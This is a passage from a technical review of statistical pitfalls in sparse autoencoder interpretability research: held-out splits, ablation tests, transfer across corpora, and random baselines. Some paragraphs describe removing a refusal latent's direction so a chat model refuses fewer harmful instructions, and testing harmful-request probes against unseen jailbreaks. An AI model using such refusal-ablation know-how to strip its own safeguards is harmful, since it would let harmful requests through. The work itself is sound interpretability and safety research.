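If "York" comes next at one position in 10,000, but at one in 100 of the positions where a latent fires, the enrichment is 100, the ratio of the two rates. This measure is unreliable for rare tokens. If a latent fires at $F$ of $N$ positions, including all $c$ positions where a token comes next, the enrichment is $(c/F)/(c/N) = N/F$, whether $c$ is 3 or 300. The team's first selection returned tokens that occurred as few as three times, so the team then required each concept to occur at least 60 times in the second split.

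They then took the 150 most enriched latents from each SAE, 600 in all. In the third split, they subtracted each latent's contribution from the activations and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose at positions where the concept came next ($\Delta L_C$) and at all other positions ($\Delta L_{\neg C}$). The ablation supported the concept if $\Delta L_C$ was positive and

$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\text{standard error of the difference}} > 1.96$$

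Each chosen latent had up to three matched controls: latents from the same SAE with similar firing rates and strengths but different concepts. The team tested the controls on the chosen latent's concept. They also tested directions that should certainly matter, built from the gradient of the model's score for the concept token.

| Subject model and layer | Latents tested | Chosen latents supported | Matched controls supported | Gradient directions detected |
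|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 111 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| All | 405 | 0.45 | 0.005 | |

Ablation supported 45 per cent of the chosen latents and 0.5 per cent of the controls, a difference with a 95 per cent interval of 29 to 58 percentage points. The control figure makes the difference look slightly larger because it depends on a majority vote among three controls. With one control per latent, it was 2 per cent, about what would be expected by chance at a threshold of 1.96. Enrichment therefore carries information about what a latent does.

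It's less clear why more than half of the chosen latents failed. Luck probably doesn't explain their enrichment scores, because the median was about 55, while the random and scrambled directions tested never exceeded 1.2. Some latents may have failed because the test misses real effects. It detected 90 per cent of the gradient directions on Pythia-160M, but on Pythia-410M removing those directions often had the opposite of the expected effect, so they can't validate the test there. The result also depends on the intervention. When the team switched latents on where they are normally inactive, 65 per cent of the 405 passed, though the team ran no matched controls for that version.

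The other 195 latents dropped out. Four had no suitable control, and 191 had concepts too rare in the third split to test. Of those 191, 118 shared one token, the "send" of "Townsend", which occurs 140 times in the second split, all in one article, and never in the third. The team required at least 60 occurrences to guarantee enough data, but should have counted articles instead of tokens. The problem became visible because the team split the corpus into contiguous blocks. A random split of sequences would probably have put parts of the Townsend article on both sides, and those latents would have reached the ablation test. If the latents with rare concepts count as unsupported, the share of supported latents falls from 0.45 to 0.31.

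The study can't show how much the three-way split changed the result. An earlier run without the split supported 0.46 of the chosen latents and 0.07 of the controls, but after seeing that result, the team made seven changes before the later run, including new definitions of the concept and the ablation.

### Why correlation can't settle an intervention's effect

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) offer a general reason why a well-chosen latent can fail an intervention test. They studied existing SAEs for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B on eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and adding numbers. They randomly split 8,828 prompts into 7,063 for selection and 1,765 for evaluation, then removed ten evaluation prompts that also occurred in the selection set, leaving 1,755.

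The team chose latents using the selection prompts and used the evaluation prompts for the gradients, interventions and estimates, so ordinary confidence intervals can apply to the chosen latents. However, the team calls the steering results descriptive because it set the size of each steering step using the evaluation prompts. Even with a clean split, intervals can be inaccurate. In simulations with sparse latents, nominal 95 per cent intervals covered the true value 92 to 94 per cent of the time for ablation effects, but only 82 to 84 per cent for another quantity in the analysis.

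The random split is also less strict than it looks. The main task on capitals combines 51 countries with 20 sentence templates, which gives 1,020 prompts, 832 for selection and 188 for evaluation. Almost every country in the evaluation set therefore also appears in the selection set, in about 16 other templates, so the split tests new combinations of countries and templates that were already used for selection.

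Even a perfect split would leave a correlation unable to determine what an intervention does. Let $H$ be the activation, $F(H)$ the log-probability of the right answer, and $\Delta(H)$ the change that an intervention makes to the activation. For small changes, the average effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big]$$

If $\zeta$ is a direction orthogonal to every difference between observed activations, and $x_1$ is one of those activations, then the function $G(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top(x - x_1)$ equals $F$ on every observed activation, so every correlation between latents and outputs is the same. But the gradient of $G$ differs from that of $F$ by $\zeta$, so the intervention's effect becomes $\alpha + \bar{u}^\top\zeta$, where $\bar{u}$ is the average change. Unless $\bar{u}$ lies within the directions in which the observed activations vary, some choice of $\zeta$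 can make this effect any real number.

Guo and colleagues analysed prompts in groups with the same task, answer and length. No group had more than eleven prompts, so the observed activations within a group varied in at most ten directions out of hundreds or thousands. For the median latent, over 99.9 per cent of a steering step lay outside those directions.

Larger groups would cover more directions, but two problems would remain. Suppose two parts of the activation always have the same value and the model uses only the second. The first part predicts the output perfectly on any number of held-out prompts, yet changing it alone does not affect the output. The other problem is that a fitted line can have the wrong slope when the true relationship is curved. If the output is $x^3$ and the data contain only $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, the fitted line has a slope of 1, while the true slope at both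 points is 3.

This limit applies to anyone working from activations and outputs alone, but researchers who have the subject model can compute the gradient or run the intervention. Gradients predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of the single-latent ablations that had an effect, while a linear probe fitted to the last token did so in only 17 to 35 per cent. The probe scored so low partly because it predicts no change when the latent is inactive at the last token, which the team counted as a miss.

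The choice of score also affected which latents ranked highest. The team used several rules to choose sets of up to ten latents, then ablated each set on prompts not used to choose it. In all 28 combinations of model and task, sets chosen by gradient had a larger average effect than sets chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by probe coefficient. Their average effect was also larger than that of sets chosen by a more elaborate statistical measure of importance in 23 of the 28 combinations, but the interval for that difference includes zero. The gradient rule has an advantage because it selects for the effect that the test measures. Held-out prompts prevent lucky choices from inflating that advantage, but a larger effect isn't necessarily more useful.

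### Knockoffs

Some methods correct for the search over latents without setting any data aside. One such method, Model-X knockoffs, controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among everything selected. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies it to latents that might track whether a film review is positive.

For each latent, the method generates a knockoff, a column of artificial values that correlates with the other latents as the original does but is made without looking at the labels. A classifier is then fitted to the originals and the knockoffs together, with a penalty that pushes most of its coefficients towards zero. Each latent's score is

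$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the coefficient of the latent and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ that of its knockoff. If a latent is useless, the classifier has no reason to prefer it to its knockoff, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with scores below $-t$ is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones have scores above $t$. For a target rate $q$, the method uses the smallest $t$ for which

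$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\max\big(1,\ \#\{j : W_j \ge t\}\big)} \le q$$

Enkhbayar used 4,096 reviews, Pythia-70M and an SAE with 32,768 latents. He kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation and set $q$ to 0.1. The method selected 129 of them, which means that at most 11 had scores at least as far below zero as the selection threshold was above it. He concludes that about 25 per cent of the candidates carry real information about sentiment and the other 75 per cent are noise or spurious correlations.

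The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. The 512 candidates are under 2 per cent of the latents. He chose them without using the labels, so the choice doesn't favour false discoveries, but the results give no evidence about the remaining latents, and those that fire rarely had little chance of being included. The method also limits only false findings among the latents it selects, so it may miss relevant latents. Knockoffs test whether a latent adds information beyond what the other latents provide, so if two latents both fire on words of praise, the method may reject one or both even though each tracks sentiment.

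The 10 per cent guarantee is doubtful too. It requires knockoffs with the right joint distribution, but Enkhbayar draws them from a normal distribution, whereas latents are never negative and are usually zero. For example, the latent with the third-highest score fires on 5 per cent of reviews, while a normally distributed knockoff is nonzero on practically all of them. The classifier can therefore treat the two differently even if neither is useful. Enkhbayar acknowledges the normal approximation in the abstract but says in the introduction that the method does not assume normality.

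The paper reports the classifier's accuracy only on its training data (77.4 per cent), although the review dataset has tens of thousands of other sentences. Testing the 129 latents on some of these held-out sentences would be a simple way to check how many still predict sentiment, without any assumption about their distribution.

### Hypothesis generation

The position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) accepts that many other methods work well when researchers already know the concept they want. It argues that SAEs are more useful for listing concepts that nobody thought to look for. Such a search involves many more comparisons, so a fair test matters more.

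Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, present a method for finding what in a text predicts an outcome, such as which headlines get clicks. They train an SAE on embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole text, and select the latents that best predict the outcome. A language model then turns each selected latent into a hypothesis about what attracts clicks. It compares texts that strongly activate the latent with texts that don't activate it and describes the difference, for example "mentions being surprised or shocked".

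Movva and colleagues form the hypotheses on one part of the data and test them on another, correcting for the number of hypotheses. In the test, a language model judges which of the new texts fit a latent's description, so a latent that predicts clicks well but has a poor description will fail. On synthetic data, where the right answers are known, their method recovered those answers better than the baselines did, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1) at least 0.06 higher.

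A held-out test can't rule out a confounding variable. If headlines about celebrities get more clicks and also mention surprise more often, surprise will predict clicks in both the selection data and the held-out data, even if it doesn't cause any clicks. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) selects latents that predict the outcome beyond what variables named by the researcher, such as topic, already explain.

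Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, instead uses an SAE already trained on an outside corpus and treats that training as the step that generates the hypotheses. Because none of the study's own data went into forming them, all of it is available for testing, but the test has to account for a very large number of hypotheses.

### One large correction or a split?

The simplest way to allow for many tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For 16,384 latents and an error rate of 5 per cent, each latent needs a p-value below 0.05/16,384, or about 3 in a million, which is a z-value of 4.7. A researcher can instead pick the best 20 latents on half of the data and test only those on the other half. The threshold is then 0.05/20, or a z-value of 3.0.

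The lower threshold helps less than it appears to, because the same correlation gives a smaller z-value when there are fewer examples. A z-value of 4.7 with 1,000 prompts corresponds to a correlation of 0.148, and a z-value of 3.0 with 500 prompts corresponds to a correlation of 0.135, which is only slightly lower. The latent also has to make the shortlist. If the other 16,383 latents are unrelated to the concept, the twentieth-best of them will have a z-value of about 3.2 on the first half, and the real latent needs a higher one. The table gives the approximate chance of finding a single real latent.

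| True correlation | Correct for 16,384 tests on all 1,000 prompts | Pick 20 on 500 prompts, test on the other 500 | The same split, if the latent is certain to be shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7% | 3% | 22% |
| 0.15 | 53% | 35% | 63% |
| 0.20 | 95% | 83% | 93% |
| 0.25 | over 99% | 99% | over 99% |

When the researcher uses the same score to make the shortlist and to test it, correcting for all the latents finds more at every strength in the table, and it isn't limited to 20 findings. A less strict correction increases this advantage when many latents are real. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate, sorts the $m$ probabilities from smallest to largest and accepts the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest number such that the $k$-th probability is at most $kq/m$. If 100 of the 16,384 latents pass at $q = 0.05$, the threshold is a z-value of only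 3.6.

Splitting finds more when the shortlist comes from something better than the noisy score on 500 prompts. The last column shows the best case, where the real latent always makes the list, and there the split does better for true correlations below about 0.18. Reading the latents' explanations might come close to this for a concept that is easy to name. The shortlist could also come from a large set of cheap labels from a language model, which would leave all 1,000 carefully labelled prompts for the test and lower the required correlation to about 0.10.

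A split is also the practical choice when the test is an intervention. Ablating 20 latents on 500 prompts takes 10,000 runs of the subject model, while ablating all 16,384 on 1,000 prompts takes over 16 million. A split also allows a less extreme threshold, which helps with latents that fire on only a few prompts. The normal approximation behind these z-values is poor for such latents, and the error is usually much worse at a threshold of 3 in a million than at 1 in 400.

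## Do results from one corpus hold on another?

Results from one corpus often hold only partly on another. An SAE trained on one large collection of web text usually reconstructs other web text fairly well. But training on different text can produce quite different latents, and a classifier built on the latents can do worse on prompts unlike those it was trained on. A random held-out sample of the training corpus can't show these differences, because it contains the same mix of text as the training data.

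### What a random split leaves out

Divide text into kinds, such as news, code and chat, and let $s_k$ be a method's average score on new text of kind $k$. Suppose this kind makes up a share $p_k$ of the training corpus and $q_k$ of some other corpus. The expected scores on the two corpora then differ by

$$S_Q - S_P = \sum_k (q_k - p_k)\, s_k$$

A random held-out sample estimates only $S_P$. A larger sample makes that estimate more precise, but if the training corpus contains no chat, the estimate doesn't depend on $s_{chat}$.

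An explanation of a latent can also fit one corpus well and another poorly. Suppose a latent fires on contracts and chess notation, but the first corpus contains no chess. The explanation "contracts" will fit every firing in both the training and held-out text. In a second corpus, where the latent fires on 100 passages from contracts and 900 from chess columns, the explanation fits 10 per cent of the firings.

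### The BERT illusion

Before SAEs became popular, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) described this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which studied single neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly often seemed to share one simple concept, but the concept changed when the sentences came from another corpus. Across four corpora, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average. They attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the corpora, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. They advise testing an interpretation on several datasets.

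Overfitting can't explain this result, because the team fitted nothing to the sentences. They also found the illusion for linear combinations of neurons. This matters for SAEs, because their encoders also compute linear combinations. SAE training favours rarely active directions, so latents may be less prone to the illusion than neurons, but they could still show it.

Van der Ben and colleagues found that a latent's detection score can change about as much between two random draws from one corpus as between corpora, so it is easy to mistake sampling noise for an effect of the corpus. To show that a latent's apparent meaning depends on the corpus, researchers need to compare the change between corpora with the change between two samples of the same corpus.

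### Reconstructing unfamiliar text

An experiment on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model, gives an idea of how much reconstruction suffers when the corpus changes. The researchers trained two ReLU SAEs with 32,768 latents and identical settings on 400 million tokens each, one on The Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. They tested both SAEs on both kinds of text.

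| Trained on | Tested on | L0 | Explained variance | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 0.812 | 0.390 |
| The Pile | Chat | 75 | 0.754 | 0.502 |
| The Pile | The Pile | 63 | 0.808 | 0.280 |
| Chat | The Pile | 71 | 0.742 | 0.616 |

Each SAE explained about 81 per cent of the variance on its own kind of text, so testing each only on its own corpus would have shown little difference between them. On the other kind of text, each explained 6 or 7 percentage points less than the SAE trained on that text, despite using more latents per token. This shortfall is far larger than the estimated gap between training text and new text from the same corpus. The researchers averaged over only 20 passages of 2,048 tokens per corpus, so the exact figures are uncertain, but both SAEs did worse on the other's corpus.

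SAEs transfer better between similar corpora. In a comparison of SAEs for GPT-2 small, on 10,000 sequences per corpus, those trained on web text explained nearly all the variance in other web text, while those trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories, reconstructed other corpora poorly. Even between web corpora, the squared error was two to three times as high as on the SAE's own corpus. Such an increase is easy to miss when explained variance is close to 1, because a drop from 0.99 to 0.97 looks small but means that the error has tripled.

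Passage length can also cause a distribution shift within a single corpus. GPT-2 adds a vector to each token that encodes its position, up to position 1,024. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a blog post about the same model, found that the average value of the latents rose and fell regularly along the passage, and that this pattern disappeared when the author shuffled the position vectors or set them to zero. An SAE trained on passages of 128 tokens, the post's standard length, is never trained on positions from 129 onwards. Held-out passages of the same length don't contain those positions either, so anyone who plans to use such an SAE on long prompts should measure its reconstruction there.

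### Different text, different latents

A good reconstruction score on a second corpus doesn't show that training on that corpus would have produced the same latents. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* trained TopK SAEs with 12,288 latents on different corpora and compared their latents. It counted a latent as matched if the other SAE had a latent with a similar enough decoder direction.

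| What differed between the two SAEs | Latents matched |
|---|---|
| TinyStories or RedPajama | 6% |
| TinyStories or The Pile | 11% |
| OpenWebText or TinyStories | 15% |
| OpenWebText or RedPajama | 24% |
| The Pile or RedPajama | 29% |
| Only the seed, both trained on OpenWebText | 55% |
| Only the seed, both trained on TinyStories | 56% |

The last two rows are a baseline. Changing the corpus altered the latents considerably more than changing the seed did, even when both corpora were broad web collections. Several latents could match the same partner, which inflates all the percentages, and the post's results cover only one small subject model.

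The experiment on Qwen shows what such a difference can mean for one specific concept. Chat models refuse many harmful requests, and earlier work had found a single direction in their activations that largely controls this. Researchers estimate this refusal direction by subtracting the average activation at the end of harmless instructions from the average at the end of harmful ones:

$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

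If an SAE has learned the relevant concepts, a few of its decoder directions $d_1, \dots, d_k$ should be enough to rebuild $r$. The researchers chose the $k$ latents whose average values differed most between the two sets of instructions, fitted the coefficients $c_i$, and measured the relative error

$$\frac{\big\|r - \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i d_i\big\|^2}{\|r\|^2}$$

The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to achieve a lower error than one latent from the chat SAE. The chat latent fired at the end of harmful requests, just before the model would refuse. The closest latent in the Pile SAE seemed to track references to harm more broadly and often fired on words such as "bomb". The researchers then removed each latent's direction from the model's activations and gave the model 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat latent's direction prevented more refusals than removing the Pile latent's,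 and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself.

The training text affected how well an SAE reconstructed the refusal direction more than the version of the model did. An SAE trained on chat text using activations from the base model, before chat training, reconstructed the direction better than one trained on The Pile using the chat model's activations. Only one SAE was trained for each combination of text and model, so some of the differences between individual latents could be due to the random seed.

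### Text written by the subject model

Researchers can avoid depending on an outside corpus by having the subject model write the training text. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) prompted each model with only its start-of-text token and trained SAEs on 100 million tokens of the output (150 million for Llama 3.1 8B). They expected these SAEs to be more stable because they thought that text unlike anything the model had learned to handle produces spurious latents.

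Training SAEs on a model's own text improved stability across seeds only in comparison with training on instruction datasets, which were unfamiliar to the Pythia models in this test. On Pythia 2.8B, two SAEs with different seeds shared 29 per cent of their latents when trained on the model's own text, and 13 to 22 per cent when trained on instructions. On Pythia 1.4B, however, two of the three instruction datasets did as well as the model's own text. In all five models compared, SAEs trained on web text from The Pile shared more latents across seeds than those trained on self-generated text.

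Cho and colleagues also trained classifiers on the SAEs' reconstructions. Classifiers that used SAEs trained on self-generated text were the most accurate in 12 of 18 combinations of model and task, but they led by less than a percentage point in 11 of those 12, and at worst they trailed by almost 7 points. Self-generated text had a clearer advantage in making latents that fired on more than a tenth of random token sequences less common. It did so in five of the seven models, although such latents made up less than 1 per cent of the total with every training corpus.

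Self-generated text is also a limited sample. The first tokens of the passages from Llama 3.1 8B covered only about 10 per cent of its vocabulary, and people's prompts can contain things that the model would rarely write unprompted. A random split of this text, like a random split of The Pile, would not test an autoencoder on kinds of text that the corpus lacks.

### Harmful intent and new jailbreaks

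In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE latents help detect harmful requests on data that differs from the training data. They expected a probe using only a few latents to capture the main concepts rather than incidental patterns, and therefore to transfer better than a dense probe, which uses the whole activation.

Their training prompts combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, two public datasets. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. They also added harmless prompts that look harmful, such as ones asking how many words a harmful request contains. There were 4,046 training prompts and 1,014 held-out prompts of the same kind. Another 3,850 prompts came from different datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises absent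 from the training set. The model studied was the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training prompts, 1.0 on held-out prompts of the same kind and 0.999 on new kinds of prompt. No single latent could separate even the training prompts. A probe on about 20 latents fit the training set and did nearly perfectly on the held-out prompts, but it did distinctly worse on the new kinds. A random split alone would therefore have suggested that 20 latents were enough.

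To see whether the SAE itself was losing information, Smith and colleagues trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstructions and compared them with probes on the original activations.

| SAE | Drop on training prompts | Drop on held-out prompts of the same kind | Drop on new kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

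Using the original SAE's reconstructions degraded the model's performance about 27 times as much on the new kinds of prompt as on ordinary held-out prompts. The experiment changed the datasets and the jailbreaks together, so it can't show which caused the difference.

Smith and colleagues divide what a probe can learn into noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise is specific to the training examples, so a random split exposes it. Spurious correlations hold throughout the original dataset but not elsewhere. In an early version of their data, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks. The harmless prompts, from Alpaca, included questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. That latent would have scored well on the test set of any random split. The team noticed the problem by inspecting what the latent responded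 to, then made the formatting of the two datasets consistent. This correction also helped the dense probe, so the comparison somewhat understates the usefulness of SAEs.

The team also added the probes' training prompts to the text used to fine-tune the SAEs, in some cases several times over. This reuse made no significant difference to the probes' performance, though the results were noisy. The published comparison covers the new kinds of prompt, which weren't in the added text, so it shows that the reuse didn't help the probes transfer. It is weaker evidence about whether reuse inflates scores on the reused prompts.

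Researchers disagree about what the failure means for SAEs. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not yield sparse probes that transfer better. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers transfer better when they depend on only a few concepts. He thought a fairer test would be to have people read the latents and decide which ones the classifier may use. A member of the DeepMind team replied that such a large gap still suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concepts. Marks's objection is a reasonable point about SAE quality, but it doesn't change the lesson about data, which is that the sparse probes looked nearly perfect on held-out prompts and did worse when the kind of prompt changed.

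### Mixed results in vision

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) report that SAEs improve performance on unfamiliar data. They ran three image models on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, and trained an SAE on each model's outputs. For each model, they trained one linear classifier on the original activations and another on the SAE's latents. They tested both on ImageNet's validation images and on four other collections with the same labels. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from using the latents instead of the original activations.

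| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | +0.6 | +2.2 | −1.9 |
| New photographs | +0.5 | +2.4 | −2.2 |
| Pencil sketches | +1.2 | +0.3 | −3.4 |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult | +3.6 | −2.5 | −2.4 |
| Paintings, cartoons and other art | −8.8 | −1.8 | −4.1 |

The SAE helped in only five of the twelve comparisons on unfamiliar images. With DINOv2, the model with the best results, the SAE helped on three of the four collections, but accuracy on artistic images fell so much that the average across the four dropped by 0.9 points. Olson and colleagues note that more tuning might have improved the classifiers on the original activations.

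These results don't contradict the DeepMind experiment. The image classifiers could use all the latents, which outnumbered the values in the activation eight to one, while the sparse probes used about 20. The two studies also changed the data in different ways. Together they give little reason to assume that building a classifier on SAE latents will make it transfer better. The vision results also show that the outcome can depend on which unfamiliar data researchers choose, since the DINOv2 SAE looked beneficial on sketches but harmful on paintings.

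### Training on the domain itself

If an SAE learns the concepts that are common in its training text, researchers who want to study chats or biology can train it on chats or biology. This is the opposite of keeping the training text separate from the material under study, but it is useful because a concept that is rare in the training text may get no latent of its own. Suppose a type of request accounts for one token in a million on the web and one in a thousand in chats. Then 400 million training tokens would include 400 tokens of these requests if the text came from the web, and 400,000 if it came from chats.

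Training an SAE on chat data can help, and the chat SAE's refusal latent is one example. In the DeepMind experiment, fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half of the gap between the latent-based probes and the dense probe. It recovered less of the information lost in reconstruction, reducing the drop on new kinds of prompt from 0.048 to 0.039. Training from scratch on chat data worked about as well as fine-tuning, so Smith and colleagues recommend fine-tuning an SAE trained on general text on a little chat data, which takes less compute than training from scratch.

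Specialised collections are often small, which makes overfitting more likely. Replay experiments by Koriagin and colleagues suggest that an SAE needs about 1,200 distinct activations per latent, so a collection of 5 million tokens would be enough for only about 4,000 latents. This is a rough guide because the experiments used general web text, but fine-tuning an existing SAE is probably safer than training a wide one from scratch on a small collection.

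Training on the domain also limits the claims that the results can support. Researchers who train an SAE on some conversations and test it on others from the same service can make claims about conversations of that kind, but they can't assume that its refusal latent means the same thing in a novel where one character refuses another. Neither the training data nor the test data need contain such passages, so the researchers would have to run the SAE on fiction to find out.

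Claims about discovery are also weaker when researchers choose an SAE's training text with a concept in mind. When an SAE trained on general text develops a latent for some concept, this is evidence that the concept is prominent in how the subject model represents ordinary text. A latent for bioweapons is less surprising if researchers added text about bioweapons to the SAE's training data, as a team at Anthropic did. The latent can still be real and useful, but the researchers' choice of text helped to produce it. The absence of a good latent in a general SAE is also poor evidence that the subject model lacks the concept. The Pile SAE had no clean latent for refusal, although the model it was trained on could refuse requests.

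## What can a good score on held-out data fail to show?

A good score on held-out data shows that a result wasn't luck, but not that the SAE found features the subject model uses. If an SAE that had learned very little would score almost as well, the score is poor evidence of learning, however carefully researchers split the data.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs in which some weights stay at or near their random starting values. If the usual scores measure how well an SAE has learned the model's features, these SAEs should score much worse than ordinary ones.

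The team built three sparse autoencoders with restricted training. With a frozen decoder, each latent's direction stays random, and training changes only which inputs activate the latent and how strongly. With a frozen encoder, random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training sets only its threshold and its decoder direction. With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but the program pulls back any direction whose cosine similarity with its starting value falls below 0.8.

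The main results are for SAEs with 73,728 latents, trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B using 500 million tokens of OpenWebText. The table shows BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. "Causal editing" refers to the RAVEL test from SAEBench.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
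| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). Each pair uses the baseline that scored best on that measure, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on all of them. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 in probing but only 0.55 in editing. The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE in editing but left 45 per cent more of the variance unexplained. Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 in probing and 20 of 30 in editing. With only three seeds per SAE, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance.

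The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. If $r$ is the starting direction, the decoder can reach

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,v$$

for any unit vector $v$ at right angles to $r$. A latent can therefore reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature, whereas a random direction typically reaches only about 0.02. Its encoder is completely free, and the encoder decides where a latent fires, which is all that the interpretability test examines. A frozen encoder is a harder test of that measure, and only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5.

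Even so, probing and editing seem to depend little on how much the decoder has learned. When the team raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 in the formula to 0.31, explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691. The probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637, and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.

In one failed run on Llama-3-8B, a JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance, and its probing accuracy was 0.5, the same as guessing. Its editing score was still 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. A reader who saw only the 0.527 would not know that a useless SAE scores almost as high.

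The baselines' probing scores come from held-out examples, so they aren't luck either. Among 73,728 latents that respond to random directions, some will correlate moderately with a given concept, and the correlation persists on new text.

### Synthetic data with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 features of their own:

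$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

Each $f_i$ is a random direction in 100 dimensions, $b_i$ is 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is a strength close to 1. In the more realistic version, $p_i$ ranges from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, and about 20 features are active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the ground truth exactly.

All four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent. Explained variance therefore did not reflect a roughly fivefold difference in the number of features found. The SAEs recovered almost only the most frequent features. The top 8 per cent account for about 55 per cent of all activity in this setup, so an SAE can reduce its loss a lot without learning the rest.

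In a simpler version, every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the 3,200 features, so the task was possible. BatchTopK explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 features, counting those with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

The team argues that real networks would be harder still because their features are correlated, but the synthetic data may be harder in another respect. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, overlaps add noise of about $\sqrt{19/100} = 0.44$ to the reading of a feature whose strength is 1. With 160 active in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the noise would be 0.26. TopK's advantage also didn't carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions were again competitive with the trained one. The experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct data well while recovering features poorly, but it doesn't show what share of Gemma's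 features an SAE misses.

### SAEs on models that have learned nothing

Another baseline randomizes the subject model rather than the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with randomized versions of it. In one version they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, in another they kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input), and in a third they used the model as it was before training.

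They also needed a case where interpretation should fail, so they ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding every time the token occurred. This left no token with a consistent representation.

On the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while scores for the noise control were near chance. But on the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that the scores separate a trained one-layer model from a random one.

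A random network can produce interpretable latents because text already has sparse structure. If the input is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, a combination of new directions with the same sparse $z$. An SAE may then learn a latent that fires on the word "river". The explanation "river" will predict its firing on new passages well, even though the network has learned nothing about rivers.

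Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how many different tokens each latent responds to:

$$H = -\sum_v \pi_v \ln \pi_v$$

Here $\pi_v$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $v$. A latent that fires on one word has an entropy $H$ of 0, and one that responds equally to 20 words has an entropy of 3.0. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract. In random models it stayed lower. The noise control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy isn't evidence of quality by itself and is only useful alongside an interpretability score. The team claims only that a high average score doesn't establish that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that they learn nothing.

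### Would the same latents appear again?

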